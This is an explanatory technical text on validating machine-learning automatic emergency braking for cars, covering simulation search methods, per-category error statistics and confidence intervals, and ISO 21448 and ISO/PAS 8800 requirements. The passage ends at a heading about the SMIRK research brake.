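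The braking controller was also partly responsible for the collisions. By the stopping-distance formula, a car at 50 km/h needs between 13.5 and 22.1 metres to stop, so a well-designed controller could have avoided all three using only its 30-metre radar. A different controller would have a different region of uncertainty, so developers would have to repeat the analysis after changing the controller.

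In a second example, a small network had to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. It was 95% accurate on the validation images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of errors. Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision.

The method takes fairly little computation because steps 2 and 3 need no images and step 5 needs no driving simulation. But it finds errors only along the dimensions chosen for the search, so varying position, distance and brightness cannot find errors caused by fog or a different background. A search that finds no errors also does not prove that the system is safe. Like the other driving searches described below, these examples look for collisions or near misses. Finding false activations would require checking a second property, for example that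 the car never brakes hard when its path is clear.

### Locating a performance boundary from few simulations

The performance boundary separates the situations a particular system handles from those where it fails, whereas the braking boundary depends only on the physical situation. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) estimates the performance boundary with Gaussian process classification, a statistical method that predicts the outcomes of untested scenarios from those of similar tested ones.

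The method gives every scenario x a hidden score f(x) and assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. A function called a kernel expresses the similarity between scenarios x and x′. Batsch and colleagues used a common one:

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²))

The length ℓ determines how far each simulation's influence extends, and the software tunes it to the data. An S-shaped function then converts the score into a probability of collision. The estimated boundary runs through the scenarios where this probability is one half.

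In their test, an automated car with a radar came round a bend and met the end of a traffic jam. They varied the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the speed of the last vehicle in the jam (5 to 20 km/h) and the width of the radar's field of view (10 to 25 degrees). With 100 simulations, the method placed one point on the boundary at 47.25 km/h, 15.5 km/h and 12.25 degrees. The nearest simulated scenarios on either side had almost the same speeds, but the car crashed with a field of view of 11.4 degrees and stopped in time with 13.3 degrees.

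A hundred simulations are enough to map the boundaries roughly. Batsch and colleagues drew two sets of 100 scenarios, and the resulting boundaries differed by up to 4.5 units (apparently a mixture of km/h and degrees). With 1,000 scenarios in each set, the largest difference fell to 1.25. They checked the predictions on only 10 scenarios from each set of 100, and found no errors in one set and one error in the other. Even with no errors in 10, the true error rate could be as high as 26%.

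The computing time for the statistical model grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so the model takes about a thousand times as long to compute with ten times as many simulations. More variables also require more simulations.

The greater risk for a camera-based brake is assuming that similar scenarios have similar outcomes. Batsch and colleagues left out sensor errors, so the outcome depended on geometry and braking, which change smoothly. A trained detector can fail on one image and succeed on all similar ones. Dreossi and colleagues found such an isolated error in Inception-v3, and a Gaussian process would probably smooth it away unless one of the simulations happened to hit it. The method is therefore better suited to finding where a car runs out of stopping distance than where its detector fails.

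### Evolutionary search for braking failures

With more variables, a complete map is impractical. Nine variables with ten values each give a billion scenarios, which would take about 2,300 years to simulate at 1.2 minutes each. Evolutionary search targets the failures instead of mapping the whole space.

*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes the usual procedure, as applied to Baidu's driving software Apollo. The algorithm starts with a random set of scenarios, simulates them and scores each by how close it came to a safety violation. It then selects high-scoring scenarios as "parents", combines values from different parents to make new scenarios, and changes some values slightly at random. After many rounds, most of the scenarios are dangerous.

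Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, used simulation and search to test an industrial pedestrian AEB system. Four of their nine variables described the road and weather, and the other five described the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and position. They called a scenario critical if the system was more than 50% certain that it had detected a pedestrian in front of the car, but the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. In these scenarios, the system recognised the pedestrian but did not brake early or hard enough.

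Researchers compared ordinary evolutionary search with a version that paused regularly to build a decision tree, a set of simple conditions that separates critical scenarios from the rest. The next round of search concentrated on the conditions where critical scenarios were most common. Each version ran 15 times for 24 hours. The ordinary search found 411 distinct critical scenarios, and the version with decision trees found 731.

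The tree also describes the failures in terms that engineers can use. One critical region covered cars travelling faster than 36 km/h on bends with a radius of 15 to 40 metres, with a pedestrian crossing at less than 6.1 km/h. Engineers at IEE, the company in the study, explained that pedestrians enter the camera's view late on such bends, and said that a wider camera or a second one might help. An early version of the results had not shown bends as critical, which led the team to find an error in the TTC output that had caused them to label some collisions as non-critical.

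Evolutionary search isn't guaranteed to find the worst case, and its settings can take effort to tune, according to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021). It may also find many versions of one failure and overlook others. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, tested this on an automated parking system with a half-hidden pedestrian. They varied only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian started walking.

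To locate the failures, they first simulated a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 scenarios, which took about 43 hours. They then gave each search method 2,000 simulations and measured the average distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure the method had found, where a shorter distance means better coverage.

| Method | Average distance (broadest definition of failure) |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.073 |
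| Particle-swarm search | 0.106 |
| Evolutionary search with a reward for variety | 0.153 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.231 |

Random sampling covered the failures best. With the strictest definition of failure, it still had the best (lowest) average, but its lead over both versions of evolutionary search could have been due to chance.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute the result to how these searches score scenarios. One score measured how close the car came to the pedestrian, and another measured the car's speed at that moment. The algorithm favours scenarios that no other scenario beats on both scores. On a graph of the two scores, these scenarios lie along a line, while the failures fill an area, so the search concentrates on the edge of that area.

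Evolutionary search can still be useful. With only three variables, 2,000 random scenarios cover the space well, but they would cover a space of nine variables much more thinly. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier study of a pedestrian-warning system found evolutionary search better than random testing. A sensible plan is to use evolutionary search to look for severe failures and random sampling to see how widely failures are spread.

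The definition of failure also determines what a search can find. In a pedestrian-braking scenario, *SimFusion* (2026) counts a failure if the car is still moving when it is less than a metre from the pedestrian. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues required an impact at more than 30 km/h, which steers the search away from slow collisions. But in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, all 75 of the brake's misses with a vehicle ahead were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, in which the measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact. Random trials revealed this fault, which a search for fast impacts would probably have missed.

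### Weak categories found from a model's errors

Another approach is to take labelled images that a model got wrong and find what they have in common. The radiologist in the collapsed-lung study did this by eye. Software can now do much of this work, which machine-learning researchers call "slice discovery".

Many such tools use a large pretrained network to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers, and then look for clusters with many errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that a person may have to inspect a cluster to find out what defines it. Without a clear definition, developers do not know what new data to collect. The paper instead looks for weaknesses only along dimensions that people have defined in advance.

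*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) generates the descriptions automatically. It first produces visual attributes relevant to the task, then searches combinations of them for those where the model makes many errors. The search must be efficient because the number of combinations grows quickly, as in AIST's example. It can also predict weak categories that are missing from the validation data, but someone then has to collect images to confirm them.

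*GH-ESD* (2025) describes a method that analyzes individual objects instead of whole images. This suits pedestrian detection, because a detector may find an adult and miss a child in the same picture. The method uses an AI model that handles both images and text to suggest causes for the errors. These suggestions can be wrong, so a statistical test checks whether errors become steadily more likely as the suspected cause becomes stronger. For example, if the suggested cause were a parked car hiding the pedestrian, the miss rate should rise with the share of the body hidden.

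Discovered categories can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. But unlike categories fixed beforehand, they are selected by the software for their high error rates, and some of those rates will be high by chance. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 separate categories of 50 images each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in all of them. The worst category will typically contain about 13 errors, an error rate of 26%, even though the model is no weaker there than elsewhere. On new images from the same category, the error rate would be about 10%.

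A discovered category may also have little to do with braking. If the detector does worst on distant pedestrians, the tool may report them even though the car does not yet have to brake. Like corner cases defined by the training data, discovered categories are likely to change when developers retrain the model. Testers can avoid most of these problems by writing a rule that defines the category, checking that the category affects the braking decision, and measuring the error rate again on cases the tool has not seen.

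### From the simulator to the road

A failure found in simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the system being tested. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search on the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene, a straight road with one pedestrian, and then repeated each simulator's scenarios in the other.

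| | Found in PreScan | Found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a collision or near miss | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, system failed to detect the pedestrian | 229 (57%) | 236 (59%) |
| Same failure in the other simulator | 78 of 229 (34%) | 212 of 236 (90%) |

The totals are almost identical, but about two-thirds of the PreScan failures disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 of them, the situation was still dangerous but the system now detected the pedestrian. In another 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, because the two simulators calculate movement differently. The pedestrian was also a man who swung his arms as he ran in one simulator and a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter in the other. Only a car speed of 72 km/h or more reliably predicted failure in both simulators.

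Running each failure in a second simulator is therefore a useful check, but two simulators can share the same mistake. The most reliable check is to test a real car on a closed road. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports such a test of an automated vehicle in two scenarios similar to ones found by a search. The vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs with a pedestrian emerging from a hidden position, and failed to avoid a scooter in 9 of 15 runs with a left turn, even though the testers had made both scenarios easier for safety reasons. These results show that the failures also occur outside the simulator, but not how common they are, because each set of 15 runs repeated a single scenario.

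Simulated images can also make a system look better than it is, because a scene without lens dirt, glare or unusual clothing may be easier for a detector than a real street. Repeating only the failed scenarios with a real car would not reveal this, so the tester should also repeat some that the system passed in simulation.

A search that sets fog and visibility separately can produce impossible cases, such as thick fog with a clear view. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues prevented this with constraints, for example that visibility is at its maximum when there is no fog. Implausible behaviour is harder to rule out. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the other vehicles in a motorway simulation by rewarding them for crashes, which made them drive more aggressively than normal traffic. An engineer then has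 to judge whether any real driver would behave that way.

Other cases are possible, but braking could not prevent the collision. A search for the fastest impacts will tend to select pedestrians who step out when the car is already too close to stop. The corridor study's check for unavoidable collisions can remove these cases from the list of misses.

### Why searched cases do not give a failure rate for the road

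The share of failures in a search says little about the system's failure rate in traffic. Sun and colleagues' formula shows why:

P(failure) = sum over all scenarios X of P(failure | X) × P(X)

P(failure | X) is the probability that the system fails in scenario X, and P(X) is how often that scenario occurs within the ODD. A search does not change P(failure | X), but it does change how often X appears in the tests, because it runs dangerous scenarios much more often than they occur in the ODD.

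A search that concentrates on difficult encounters produces a higher failure rate than the brake would have on the road. Suppose a brake fails in half of all encounters on tight bends with a crossing pedestrian, and in 0.01% of all others. If such bends make up one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate on the road is about 0.015%. If a search spends 60% of its simulations on these bends, about 30% of the simulated encounters end in failure. This effect appears in one run by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, where the share of critical scenarios rose from 21% of the first 1,200 to 42% of 3,367 after several rounds, although the brake had not changed. Even the 21% was not a road rate, because the team had chosen the initial scenarios for variety, regardless of how often they occur.

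Searched cases are also biased against the model used to find them. Suppose two models each miss 10% of 1,000 near-boundary apply encounters, and their misses are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the 100 encounters that the first model missed, the first model misses all of them and the second misses about 10. The second model looks far better, although the two are equally good. The same bias arises when developers compare a retrained model with its predecessor on the predecessor's failures.

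One way to reduce this bias is to find the cases with a separate model. In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) had one person drive in a simulator while seeing only the output of a deliberately undertrained network. A second person saw the normal image and took over when the situation became dangerous, which happened every 3.34 kilometres on average. Kowol et al. estimated from accident reports that automated cars on real roads did something wrong at least once every 775,335 kilometres. The difference is mainly due to the poor network, so it cannot be used to judge any car's safety.

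Kowol and colleagues then used 50 of these cases to retrain a network and tested it in new drives. The network averaged 13.8 kilometres between takeovers, compared with 7.7 for a network trained on the original data. These averages come from only 11 and 13 takeovers, so the improvement is uncertain, but new drives are a fairer test than the 50 cases.

The most reliable remedy is to keep searched and sampled cases in separate sets. The tester draws sampled cases from recordings, or at random from a written range of conditions, without looking at how the model performs on them. Only sampled cases should count toward a category's miss rate. In the invented example, Model A missed 120 of 300 near-boundary apply encounters. Adding 100 failures from a search would raise its miss rate from 40% to 55% (220 of 400) without any change in how it brakes.

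Cases found by search can still lead to better categories. If a search finds failures on tight bends, the tester can define a category for bends with a radius below 40 metres and sample new encounters from it. The miss rate in those encounters is a fair estimate of the miss rate for the category, and the tester can later weight it by how often such bends occur in traffic. The tester can still use the original failures to check each new version of the software.

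## Reporting and judging results for each category

Testing a system on labelled and sorted encounters gives an error count for each category. To judge these counts, a reviewer also needs to know how much chance could have affected them and what error rate is acceptable.

### A results table with intervals and limits

This table shows Model A's results on the 100,000 invented encounters. The limits are also invented. In a real test, engineers would set them before running the model.

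| Category | Independent encounters | Errors | Rate | 95% interval | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear release | 95,000 | 95 false activations | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% | 0.2% | Met |
| Near-boundary release | 3,500 | 140 false activations | 4% | 3.4% to 4.7% | 5% | Met |
| Clear apply | 1,200 | 12 misses | 1% | 0.6% to 1.7% | 1% | Not determined |
| Near-boundary apply | 300 | 120 misses | 40% | 35% to 46% | 10% | Not met |

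The 95% interval is the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole test many times with new encounters, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The system meets a limit if the whole interval lies below it and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses the same three outcomes for a lidar-based car detector.

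Patel and Jung recommend treating a "not determined" condition as unverified, rather than passed, and recording more independent data. Model A missed exactly 1% of the clear apply encounters, but its true miss rate could be 1.7%. If a larger test found 8 misses in 1,600 encounters (0.5%), the upper end of the interval would be 0.98% and the model would meet the limit.

Model B does no better overall against these limits. Its false activation rate in clear release encounters is 0.3% (0.27% to 0.34%), above the limit of 0.2%, and its other three results are undetermined. It missed 10% (7% to 14%) of the near-boundary apply encounters. Neither model is ready, and the two need different improvements.

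A complete report would also give the number of undecided cases in each category, and would list late braking and unavoidable collisions separately.

### How many encounters a category needs

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which works better than simpler ones when errors are rare. If the system makes errors in a share p of n encounters, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

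with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose a tester divides the 300 near-boundary apply encounters into ten groups of 30, and Model A misses 12 in one group. Then p is 0.4, the top line is 0.464 ± 0.187, and the bottom line is 1.128. The interval runs from about 25% to 58%. For all 300 encounters, with 120 misses, it runs from about 35% to 46%. Ten times as many encounters make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks roughly with the square root of n.

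The calculation is simpler if the system makes no errors. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of getting through n independent encounters without a miss. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 encounters without a miss show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 encounters, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of encounters needed is 3 divided by the miss-rate limit.

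These numbers are minimums. If the system misses once, the tester needs 473 encounters to show a miss rate below 1%. The calculation also puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the minimum from 299 to 368. Near-boundary apply encounters make up only 0.3% of the invented test set, so a tester who collected encounters in their natural proportions would need about 100,000 in total to get 299 of them.

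In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) give an example of how unevenly real data can cover different conditions. They ran a recent object detector on 10,000 street images and counted how many of the people in them it detected. The intervals below come from applying Wilson's formula to their counts.

| Conditions | People | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 8,549 | 34.7% | 34.1% to 35.3% |
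| Clear, day | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35.0% | 33.6% to 36.4% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 157 | 41.9% | 37% to 47% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 77.3% | 57% to 90% |

The interval for fog is wide but probably still too narrow, because some of the 22 people may have been in the same image.

Small categories are also sensitive to wrong labels. If someone mislabelled 1% of the people in the clear daytime images as being in fog, the fog category would gain about 28 people the detector had found and 15 it had missed, and its miss rate would fall from 77% to 49%. Herd and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake and found that it affected the small category much more than a larger one.

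### Successive images are not independent

All these calculations assume independent cases, but successive images from one encounter are not independent, because the pedestrian's clothing, the light and the background hardly change in a tenth of a second.

Suppose a system is tested on 30 encounters, each with a different pedestrian and 40 images. It misses the pedestrian in every image of 12 encounters and detects her in every image of the other 18. The miss rate is 40% whether we count encounters (12 of 30) or images (480 of 1,200), but counting images gives a confidence interval of 37% to 43%. The correct interval is 25% to 58%, because the test contains only 30 separate pedestrians.

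Real images are rarely as alike as this. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives a standard approximation for the number of independent observations that N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff ≈ N × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one observation and the next, and the formula assumes that the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each step. With ρ = 0.9, 40 images carry about as much information as two independent ones, and with ρ = 0.5, about as much as 13. A faster camera does not help much, because images taken closer together are more alike. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) corrects its sample sizes for this reason.

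Another method avoids estimating ρ. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a public dataset with 6,019 test images from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. To calculate an interval, the researchers draw 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, keep all the evaluated images from each, and recalculate the score. They do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. This works for almost any score, but not for a category without errors, because every repetition would also have no errors and the interval would have no width.

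Patel and Jung show that whether a test is conclusive can depend heavily on whether images or whole recordings are counted as independent. They chose settings for their detector under one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it still met a limit on wrong detections under another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 were conclusive when they counted each image as independent, but only 5 were when they counted whole recordings. The 968 rainy daytime images in their data came from just 24 scenes, far fewer than the 299 needed for a limit of 1%.

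Separate encounters can be related too. Twenty pedestrians filmed at one crossing on one wet afternoon share the same light, background and camera. The tester should record which drive each encounter came from, and resample whole drives if many encounters come from only a few.

### Many categories and the worst one

The more categories a test has, the more likely chance alone will produce a wrong verdict. With a 95% interval, a category whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to fail. With 12 such categories, the chance that at least one appears to fail is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%, and the chance that at least one appears to pass is the same.

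Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results that a safety argument relies on. With 12 categories and a total of 5%, each category would get 0.42%. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each would then take 546 encounters without a miss instead of 299, a moderate increase for 12 verdicts instead of one.

Whether the correction is necessary depends on how engineers will use the results. If they plan to enable the brake only in the conditions where it passed, they need the correction, because one lucky pass is enough to cause harm. If they will release the system only when every category passes, a system with one bad category can get through only if that category passes by luck, and the chance of that is 2.5% even without the correction. The greater risk is then rejecting a good system. If each of 12 satisfactory categories has a 90% chance of passing, all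 12 will pass only 28% of the time.

A sensible way to judge by the worst category is to require every category to meet its own limit. Judging by the highest observed error rate is unsound because that rate is partly due to chance, as with the weak categories that software discovers. Comparing raw rates also treats a 4% error rate in a near-boundary category as worse than a 1% rate in a clear one, even though the 1% rate may be much further above its limit.

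The main objection to a worst-category rule is that one small or very difficult category can hold back a system that would save lives overall. Whether this objection holds for an emergency brake depends on the type of error. A brake that misses 40% of pedestrians in fog still responds to the other 60%, so switching it off in fog would make those pedestrians less safe. The developers should improve it and tell drivers about the weakness. If the brake activates falsely too often in fog, the case for restricting it there is much stronger.

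### A required confusion matrix for each condition

*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) includes the idea of setting separate requirements for each driving condition. Kuwajima and colleagues published a fuller version in 2019 with four conditions. Each condition has an expected share of the test data and a required confusion matrix, a table that compares the true type of object with the model's prediction. Their example has only two types, pedestrians and vehicles, so two percentages are enough to specify each matrix.

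| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians correctly recognised | Vehicles correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

A test set of 10,000 objects would contain 4,000 from fine days, 3,000 from fine nights, 2,000 from rainy days and 1,000 from rainy nights. If pedestrians followed the same proportions, a model that just met each requirement would recognise 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85% = 88% of them overall. A model that recognised 92.2% in the first three conditions but only 50% on rainy nights would also reach 88%, but it would fail the requirement for rainy nights.

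Kuwajima and colleagues want developers and their customers to agree on this table as part of the specification. They contrast this with the usual practice of collecting whatever data are available and setting some aside for testing, which leaves it unknown how the test relates to real driving. They also point out that driving conditions change, so someone has to keep comparing the expected shares with what cars encounter.

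The example would need changes for an emergency brake. Mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle may not matter if the car brakes for both, and the matrix has no row for an empty road, so it cannot include a limit on false activations. A matrix of decisions to apply or release the brake would solve both problems.

The reason for the different percentages is also debatable. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest giving priority to pedestrians on fine days and to vehicles on rainy nights, because there are many of each in those conditions. This may reduce the total number of errors, but it allows a higher risk for each person who walks on a rainy night.

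### From category rates to risk on the road

Testers can also estimate how often a system will fail in real traffic by weighting each category's error rate by how often that kind of encounter occurs. In the original mix, Model A misses 132 required brakings per 100,000 encounters and Model B misses 42. In the invented city-centre mix, where clear apply cases make up 2% of encounters and near-boundary apply cases 3%, Model A would miss 1,220 and Model B 320. The same models would miss more because dangerous encounters are more common in this mix.

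*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through a calculation of this kind for an automated car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's lidar detector produces ten readings, or frames, a second. Its tracking software stops tracking a vehicle after nine missed frames in a row, and five more frames without braking can cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames during an approach of up to 55 frames.

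The researchers divided the data into crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all other scenes. To allow for chance, they used the upper end of a 99% interval for each category's miss rate and share of scenes.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
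| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the risk per approach | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the estimated risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them, because few crowded frames were tested. If the true miss rate in crowded scenes were the observed 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses would be about 1 in 10 million. Testing more crowded frames would probably reduce the estimate greatly without any change to the detector.

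The calculation assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, so it could greatly underestimate the risk. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If this happened with only one stopped car in 1,000, the risk would be at least 100 in 100,000 approaches, ten times their estimate.

An estimate of total risk is useful for deciding whether a system does more good than harm, and for finding the category where an improvement would help most. But it cannot replace a limit for each category. Model A's combined miss rate of 8.8% (7.5% to 10.3%) would meet a combined limit of 11%, even though its miss rate in near-boundary cases is 40%.

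Separate limits are also more reliable when the mix of traffic changes. Patel and Jung point out that a weighted average cannot exceed its highest component. If a system's miss rate is below 10% in every category, its combined miss rate will be below 10% in any mix of those categories, as long as the encounters within each category stay similar.

### Setting limits under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. In the standard, an acceptance criterion is the acceptable level of risk, and a validation target is a value that a test must reach to show that the system meets that criterion.

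*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) finds that none of the standard's main clauses on risk requires developers to express it as a number. However, developers who do set criteria must show that the remaining risk is below them and that no known scenario exposes particular road users to an unreasonable risk. This second condition supports setting limits for each category, because a good average would not satisfy it.

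Developers can base a criterion on several principles. For example, they could require the new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, to prevent more harm than it causes, or to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, apply the standard's own example to AEB. It requires false activations to be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that human drivers have one such collision every 2 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that false activations are no more frequent, test cars would have to drive

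−ln(0.05) × 2 million km ≈ 6 million km

without a single one. This is stricter than necessary, because most false activations do not cause a collision. If another vehicle is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of five such cases, only one false activation in 50 causes a collision. The brake could then activate falsely once every 40,000 kilometres, and the test distance would fall to about 120,000 kilometres.

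Putze and colleagues criticise this kind of calculation for considering only one dangerous behaviour at a time, although several may lead to the same harm, and for treating the probabilities as independent of the system. For example, a driver following behind is more likely to avoid a collision after a brief, gentle activation than after a full emergency stop.

Testers still have to convert a limit per kilometre into a limit per encounter. If a car has one release encounter per kilometre, a limit of one false activation every 40,000 kilometres allows false activations in 0.0025% of those encounters. The invented table allows 0.2% for clear release encounters, 80 times as many, so its limits would be far too lenient for a real car. Clear release encounters are the easiest category, but they may need the most data because they are so common that false activations have to be extremely rare.

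There is less agreement on how to set a limit for misses. One approach, which Salay and colleagues call a risk budget, is to start with a total and divide it between categories. For every 100,000 encounters, the invented limits of 1% and 10% allow 12 misses in clear apply encounters and 30 in near-boundary ones, a total of 42. Developers could allow more misses in the near-boundary category if they allowed fewer in the clear apply category, but they should not set the limits simply to match what the current model can achieve. Borg and colleagues took most of SMIRK's limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection.

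Using the same limit for every category is simple but can be a poor fit. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI driving models, found that a single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario, combined with a limit on the share of severe errors.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles and focuses mainly on machine learning. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as a complement to ISO 21448 and to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. It recommends basing the safety requirements for an AI system partly on a definition of its possible inputs and on weaknesses discovered during use.

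Several provisions of ISO/PAS 8800 concern test data. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), reviewers check whether each requirement for a dataset traces back to a requirement for the AI system. A rule such as "at least 300 near-boundary apply encounters at night" would need to follow from a system requirement, such as a 1% limit on misses. Patel and Jung report that ISO/PAS 8800 also gives nearly identical images in the training and test data as an example of a lack of independence.

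Another provision applies directly to category results. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, its developers must identify this limitation and report it to the team responsible for the larger system. That team might then restrict the conditions in which automatic emergency braking operates or add another sensor.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. Developers of an emergency brake therefore still have to calculate these limits and defend the assumptions behind them.

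### One threshold for every category

When a category fails, the quickest remedy is to change the confidence threshold, but this affects every other category as well. These invented figures show what might happen if Model A's developers lowered its threshold:

| Threshold | Clear apply: misses | Near-boundary apply: misses | Near-boundary release: false activations | Clear release: false activations |
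|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (current) | 1% | 40% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.7% | 22% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 9% | 13% | 0.5% |
| **Limit** | **1%** | **10%** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

At a threshold of 0.3, the model finally misses fewer than 10% of the near-boundary apply cases, but it brakes falsely far too often. None of the three thresholds meets all four limits, so changing the threshold is not enough.

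A threshold that works in one condition may also fail in another. In one test, Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather that kept wrong detections to about 9% of those the system accepted. In rain, 17% of the detections accepted at the same threshold were wrong. The detector's AUC was slightly higher in rain (0.856 against 0.844), so AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

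Using a different threshold for each condition can help, but only if the car can detect which condition applies. It can estimate an object's distance, and a sensor can detect rain, although the sensor's errors then become part of the risk. The car cannot use one threshold for pedestrians who will step out and another for those who will wait, because the system has to predict which pedestrians will step out.

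Every limit on false activations needs a matching limit on misses. When Patel and Jung's detector met a 1% limit on wrong detections in a new condition, it did so by rejecting at least 71% of its correct detections.

### Keeping the test set separate

Developers who choose a threshold by trying it on the test encounters can no longer use those encounters for a fair test. Suppose they try 40 versions of a model on the same 300 near-boundary apply encounters. All the versions have a true miss rate of 10%, and their errors are unrelated. The best version will typically miss only about 19 encounters, or 6.3%, with a confidence interval whose upper end is 9.7%. It would appear to meet the 10% limit, although it is no better than the other 39. Real versions of a model tend to fail on many of the same encounters, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

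The solution is to use separate data for each step. Patel and Jung used 10% of their data to fix the list of possible thresholds, 45% to choose one and 45% to test it. They also recorded their limits, with a date, before calculating any results. In their stricter analysis, they kept all the images from one recording in the same part so that nearly identical images couldn't end up in both the selection and test data.

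Betschinske and colleagues explain that if a test allows no false activations and one occurs, the testers cannot keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because this would give a bad system extra chances to pass. They have to record the failure, correct the system if necessary and start a new test. Repeated new tests also give a bad system more chances. A system with a 5% chance of passing each test has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The final report should therefore state how many versions the developers tested and how many earlier tests those versions failed.

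## The SMIRK pedestrian braking system, tested category by category

SMIRK, the simulated research brake, is a good system for trying out these methods because Borg and colleagues published its requirements, test data, category results and safety case. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the trained part of the system is safe enough for its purpose. The work dates from 2022. ISO 21448 was still a draft when they wrote the paper, and newer versions of YOLO have appeared since. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, warns against using it in a real vehicle.

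### Eight pedestrians and five grey shapes

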